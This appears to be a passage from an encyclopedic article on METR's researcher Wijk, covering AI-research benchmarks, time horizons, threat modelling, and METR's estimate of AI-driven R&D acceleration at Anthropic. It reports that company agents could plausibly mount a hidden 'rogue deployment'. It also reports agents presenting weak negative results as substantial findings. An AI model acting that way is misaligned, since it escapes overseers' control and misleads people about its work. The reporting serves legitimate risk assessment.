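| Model | Share of runs that passed |
|---|---|
| o1-preview | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 9% |
| o3 | 19% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
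| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

These are pass rates, so they are not directly comparable with the normalised averages of 2024. An agent that makes real progress but falls short of the pass mark counts as a failure, which is why o1-preview can have a rate of 1% here even though it wrote the best kernel in the original study. The ranking of the models is also approximate. GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, passed 25% of its runs, a lower rate than the older GPT-5.

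Still, the rise from 9% to 97% within one company's models is far too large to be noise. The agents in the 2024 paper are now a historical baseline. Once a model passes nearly every run, pass rates can no longer distinguish it from stronger successors, though the original scores still could, because they continue above the reference solution. On MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, the best score similarly rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026).

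### Research without a score to improve

Later evaluators have tried to test what RE-Bench leaves out. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, GPU credits and $3,000 for model fees. The agent could not look up the answer, and no program scored its work as it went. The original researchers then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

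The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents proposed directions close to those of the original researchers, but tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and kept the same design.

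Some of these failures look much like those of 2024. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. They also finished hours early with more than half of their budget for model fees unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's scaffold, and saw nearly all the same problems.

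Two papers are an even smaller sample than RE-Bench's seven tasks. The reviewers also knew that an AI system had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The result is still informative because the agents succeeded at the engineering, so poor coding cannot explain the rejections. It supports the view that RE-Bench measures part of research ability but not the judgement needed to choose and abandon ideas.

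Unlike RE-Bench, *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) takes its 75 tasks from researchers' own unfinished projects, including their outdated files, failed attempts and earlier decisions that still apply. An agent might have to repair a script or add a table to a paper, and it passes only if it meets every item on a checklist. The best of seven models, GPT-6.1-Sol, passed 66.2% of the tasks.

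The surrounding project caused much of the difficulty. When Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general standards, three of the weaker models passed about 69% of tasks. When they also checked earlier decisions and the contents of the workspace, the same work passed only 28% to 40% of the time. In one task, two repaired scripts both resumed training, but one had changed how the model handled coordinates and calculated its errors, contrary to the paper the project was following.

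## Threat modelling and the role of chief scientist, 2025 and 2026

Wijk probably became METR's chief scientist in the middle of 2026. A third-party record of METR's staff list from that spring lists him under technical staff, and by August METR was using the new title on his page. METR doesn't give a date for the change or describe the duties of the post. The only current work it mentions on his page is threat modelling.

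By then METR had widened its work, which had mostly measured what agents can do on a computer. It now also studies whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether people could detect and contain those actions. In a November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) divided its work into capabilities, monitoring and risk assessment, and combined its older research on autonomy with its research on AI research automation under capabilities. On LessWrong, Wijk describes his job as threat modelling and "risk assessment" (his quotation marks). A risk assessment judges how far a particular company's models could get along the route described in a threat model.

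The largest such assessment publicly linked to Wijk is METR's first Frontier Risk Report, from May 2026. The introduction to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Landmark new METR report* (2026) credits Wijk and his colleague Ajeya Cotra with leading the work, though the presenter names only Cotra in the episode itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how the companies use them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it was plausible that the companies' own agents could set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without people knowing about it, and that they had a motive for doing so. Wijk's 2023 threshold concerned agents in the outside world, and he had since conceded that his argument about them did not cover harm from inside an AI company.

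### One company's share of progress

In November 2025 Wijk posted a thread on X about the threat models he was most focused on. He described it as rough thoughts and expected many of his colleagues to disagree with it, so METR may not share his priorities.

He had made a narrower point in a LessWrong comment that March. If one company automates its research, he noted, this speeds up only the share of progress which that company produces. Every company also benefits from work done elsewhere, such as published research and better chips, and that work carries on at its old pace. Suppose a company produces a share $p$ of the progress it benefits from, and automation multiplies that part by $k$. Its total rate of progress then rises by a factor of

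$$(1-p) + p\,k.$$

To use invented numbers, if a company makes 30% of the progress it benefits from and speeds up that part tenfold, total progress rises by a factor of only 0.7 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7.

The effect is strongest at the start. In the example, the company's own research now supplies 3 of the 3.7 units, or 81% of its progress, so speeding up that research further would increase its total progress almost proportionally. The calculation also assumes that the rest of the field stays constant. If rival companies automate at the same time, the other 0.7 grows as well. Wijk's point is therefore a good reason to expect a slower start, but it does not limit how fast one company could eventually progress.

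To apply this to a real company, an evaluator needs to know how good agents are at research and how much faster they make the company as a whole. METR published measurements of both in November 2026.

### Time horizons

Wijk was a co-author of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, a March 2025 paper in which METR introduced a measure with a much wider range than RE-Bench. METR collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and including the seven from RE-Bench, and estimated how long each takes a skilled human. The shortest take a few seconds and the longest many hours. It then ran the models on the same tasks and fitted a curve for each model, which gives its chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$:

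$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}.$$

Here $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and the model has an even chance of success. For example, a hypothetical model with a one-hour horizon and $\beta = 0.7$ would have about an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task, which is two halvings shorter than its horizon, and about a 20% chance on a four-hour task. A model with a one-hour horizon can therefore still fail often on tasks much shorter than an hour.

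The best public model of March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR found that the best models' horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Growth soon sped up, and nine months after publication Thomas Kwa, one of the paper's main authors, wrote that horizons had grown about sixfold, which works out to one doubling every three and a half months.

Kwa also explained that a time horizon measures the amount of sequential human labour an AI system can replace half the time, not, as is commonly thought, how long the system can work by itself. When a model succeeds, it is usually much faster than the person. Kwa put the historical error at about a factor of two in either direction, and said it was larger for newer models such as Claude Opus 4.5. A single model's horizon is therefore a rough figure, but the trend is better established because a sixfold rise is larger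 than that error.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the measure with longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Wijk is not among the eleven contributors. The paper reports that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried them. Two years earlier, human experts given a full working day still slightly outperformed models on RE-Bench.

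The update also included tasks that depend on judgement, on which the models did much worse. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, but its researchers scored the designs and considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The models also fell short of human performance in a task that involved scoring philosophical arguments.

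A likely reason is how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check each answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the test in which agents wrote two conference papers, welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised by the result. Kinniment and colleagues found that models lag on hard-to-score tasks but are improving on them too, so the gap may not last. Because of the gap, though, a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks doesn't mean that a model can replace a researcher for 27 hours.

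### Is AI already speeding up research at Anthropic?

Benchmarks measure what agents can do, but a company with excellent agents could still progress at its old pace, for example because its experiments have to wait for chips. METR therefore assessed one company directly in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report lists only METR as its author, so the work cannot be credited to Wijk personally.

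METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, doing about as much work as two and a half full-time people. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It called this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of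 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate ranges from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9, depending on how METR does the analysis. When METR includes models from all developers, it gets 1.4. METR suggests the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the view that there was one jump, with Claude Mythos, and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Someone who looks only at released models could argue for that view. With the latest of the unreleased models included, the estimate rises from the 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document to 1.9.

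METR also had to judge how much of the acceleration comes from AI, since a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people. It guesses perhaps 80%, again with substantial uncertainty, and thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI's contribution would be about 1.2 times the old one.

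Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and according to METR it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether the conclusions were right.

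The redactions matter most for judging whether progress will accelerate further. METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would prevent this, but as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Readers can compare the doubling with a public chart, but they have to trust METR's judgement about bottlenecks. One point in METR's favour is that its staff had not expected the result. Ryan Greenblatt, a member of its technical staff, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

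### From faster progress to faster researchers

Cotra (2026) discusses the assessment in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and thanks Wijk for comments. She did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, and she says the opinions in the essay are her own, so its conclusions should not be attributed to Wijk. But her first step has the same form as his 2025 comment, since she infers from a doubling of the total that the part AI speeds up must have more than doubled.

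Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the "compute multipliers", which are improvements in algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Suppose the multipliers supplied a share $s$ of earlier progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate. For total progress to double, progress on the multipliers has to speed up by a factor $k$ such that

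$$(1-s) + s\,k = 2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 1 + \frac{1}{s}.$$

If the multipliers accounted for half of earlier progress, $k$ is 3, and if they accounted for two-thirds, it is 2.5. Cotra also gives a range of 2.5 to 3, but widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

Finding a compute multiplier takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' labour. Cotra assumes that labour $L$ and experimental computing power $X$ are about equally important, so that the rate of discovery is proportional to $\sqrt{L \times X}$. If $X$ does not change, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost to labour has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, AI may now be multiplying researchers' labour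 by about ten.

Cotra compares this to a researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside, rather than to a team of ten, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. She also argues that the process could speed itself up, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on the assumption about labour and computing power. If labour had twice the weight of experiments rather than equal weight, the required increase would be only about 2.8 to 5.2 times, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, but finds it encouraging that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times from internal models. These informal reports are weak support for the estimate. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's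 February risk report and found that a staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

In the same review, METR concluded that the February report did not adequately support its case. One objection was that the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated. METR then reported finding something close to this at Anthropic in the autumn.

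### When a company should act

Anthropic has tied a threshold in its safety policy to these estimates. According to Cotra, the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute that pace to AI doing the research. Wijk proposed a similar rule in 2023, under which developers would act once an agent passed a set share of replication tasks.

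Anthropic's threshold is harder to judge than a set of tasks, which gives a pass or a fail, because it depends on an estimated rate. METR's interval for that rate, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values below and above the threshold of two. Anthropic told prospective investors in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the same evidence shows that the company has already crossed it.

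METR came close to that view in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the company's August report. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is only useful if it comes while the risk is still low.
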